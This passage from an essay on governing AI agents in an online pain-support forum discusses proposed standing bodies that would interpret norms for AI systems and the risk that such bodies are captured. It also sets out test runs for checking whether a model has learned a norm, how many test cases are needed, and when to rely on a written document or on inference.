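A forum can discuss its difficult cases in a thread, but businesses that use thousands of AI agents can't discuss every decision. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose Model Specification Institutions, standing bodies that would define and interpret norms for AI systems. Their members might sit in citizens' assemblies, expert panels or digital juries. Democratic procedures would determine how members are selected, as the law does for judges and juries, and AI developers wouldn't choose them.

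Each institution would maintain a specification document and publish an authoritative set of examples and scoring models that developers could use in training. When the document doesn't settle a case, an agent could request a ruling through an online service. The service would either pass the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide. Real juries would regularly hear cases to keep the predictions accurate.

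The essay gives the example of a retailers' association whose members agree that their agents won't give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. An official urges a retailer to drop a supplier. If the supplier opposed the official's re-election, the written agreement alone is probably enough for the agent to refuse. If the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent may need to know whether a court has confirmed the accusation and whether the labour rules are in dispute. The agent could look for a similar published example or request a ruling.

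The work involved is an obvious objection. If the pain forum's model referred ten doubtful posts a night to five members, and each member spent two minutes on each post, the volunteers would spend a total of 100 minutes on them every night. Published examples would reduce the number of referrals, but somebody has to produce and update them. An institution shared by many support forums would mean less work for each, but it would know less about any one of them.

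Human juries are also too slow when an agent needs an immediate ruling on a post in the middle of the night. A model can predict the jury's ruling at once, but its prediction is likely to be least reliable in the unusual cases where an agent most needs a ruling.

The objection about capture is harder to answer, because whoever controls the institution controls every agent that consults it. The retailers' association would decide how to treat suppliers, who have no seat in it and, unlike retailers, couldn't leave if they disliked the rules. Opening the process to everyone is also risky. Nayak and colleagues cite research in which moderators on Reddit and Twitch feared that wider participation would let people manipulate the rules. Choosing jurors by lot would make it harder to pack a jury, though some jurors would hardly know the community. For the pain forum, a reasonable compromise would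 be to draw a panel by lot from people who have been members for at least a year, and to publish the reasons for each ruling.

### Testing what the model has learned

Before the model posts, the moderators need to know whether it has learned the norm and, if not, where it goes wrong. They can find out with five runs on old or invented posts.

1. Run the model without old threads or written rules. If it already withholds advice, a later success doesn't show that it learned anything from the forum. Winiarek and colleagues screened their chats with a run like this. The moderators should use the model they plan to deploy, because another model may have different defaults.
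2. Borrow the opposing norms of Jacniacki and Bilski. Give the model the same posts twice, once with the forum's threads and once with threads from an invented forum whose members welcome practical tips. A model that behaves the same way both times is following its default style, so the moderators should count a success only if it gets both versions right.
3. Add a habit that nobody enforces, such as "soft evening", to most of the example threads. Include a few posts without it that members welcomed. If the model keeps using the sign-off, it is copying without distinguishing norms from habits. The moderators should score the habit separately from the norm.
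4. Move the norm to a new setting, as Li and colleagues did with unfamiliar floor plans. The forum might use posts from carers instead of patients, and yoga instead of magnesium. This exposes a model that has memorised examples. Posts from the "What helps" board expose the opposite fault, a norm that the model applies too widely.
5. State the norm in the prompt and repeat the test. Failures in this run come from carrying out the norm or from a badly worded statement.

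Suppose the model handles 30 per cent of posts correctly by default, 60 per cent when given the threads and 85 per cent when told the norm. The threads add 30 percentage points. The model falls short by another 25 points because it didn't fully infer the norm from the threads, and by the last 15 because it didn't follow the norm even when told.

These runs test one norm at a time. To test the layers together, the moderators need posts that bring them into conflict, such as an emergency in a thread where members keep their replies short, or an opioid user whom regulars are mocking. They should also check that the model refers a post to them when the meaning of a rule is in doubt, but doesn't refer every sad post.

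### How many cases a test needs

A test on a few dozen posts can find large faults but can't measure success precisely. For a success rate p measured on n separate cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The test by Winiarek and colleagues had 38 cases. With a success rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 38), or about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points, about a third of that size, would take about ten times as many cases (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or 385 after rounding up).

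Sampling three replies to each of 38 posts doesn't produce 114 independent cases, because if the model gets a post wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. Testing the model on 385 posts about advice shows how well it has learned the forum's norm on advice, which is what the forum needs to know, but not how well it learns norms in general.

Comparing two versions of the prompt takes fewer posts if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose adding threads to the written rules corrects 30 of 385 replies and makes 10 others wrong. The net gain is 5.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.2, so the threads very probably help. If each version had answered a different set of 385 posts, the margin would have been about 7 points, which is larger than the gain.

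The computing bill would be small compared with the work of writing and checking 385 realistic posts, which the moderators would have to do. Jacniacki and Bilski spent about $966 on 6,000 simulated chats. At their prices for Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive model they tested, all five runs of 385 chats each would cost about $760.

Rare emergencies need a separate test, because an average over all posts would hide failures in them. Even if the model sends the right person to hospital in all 60 varied test emergencies, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, so the moderators should keep a person on call or a separate emergency check even after a perfect score.

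### Choosing between a document, inference and both

The pain forum needs both approaches. Its members can state the advice norm but can't define what counts as asking. Most mistakes would only annoy somebody, but a few could cause injury. A small group of friends could rely on inference alone, while a public service that handles emergencies should rely mainly on a document. When the considerations in the table favor different approaches, the harm a mistake could cause should usually decide the choice.

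| Consideration | Use a document | Use inference | Use both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | Someone could suffer serious harm | A reply would sound odd, and members could easily correct it | Most mistakes are minor, but a few are dangerous |
| Speed of change | The norm changes more slowly than moderators revise the page | The norm changes faster than anyone can update a page | The main rule is stable, but its applications change |
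| Whether members can state the norm | They can state the rule and its exceptions | They recognise violations but can't explain them | They can state the rule but not its boundaries |
| Trust in participants | Anyone can join, and some people gain by misleading the model | Members know one another and have little reason to deceive the model | Moderators are trustworthy, but some accounts may not be, so moderators approve important changes |
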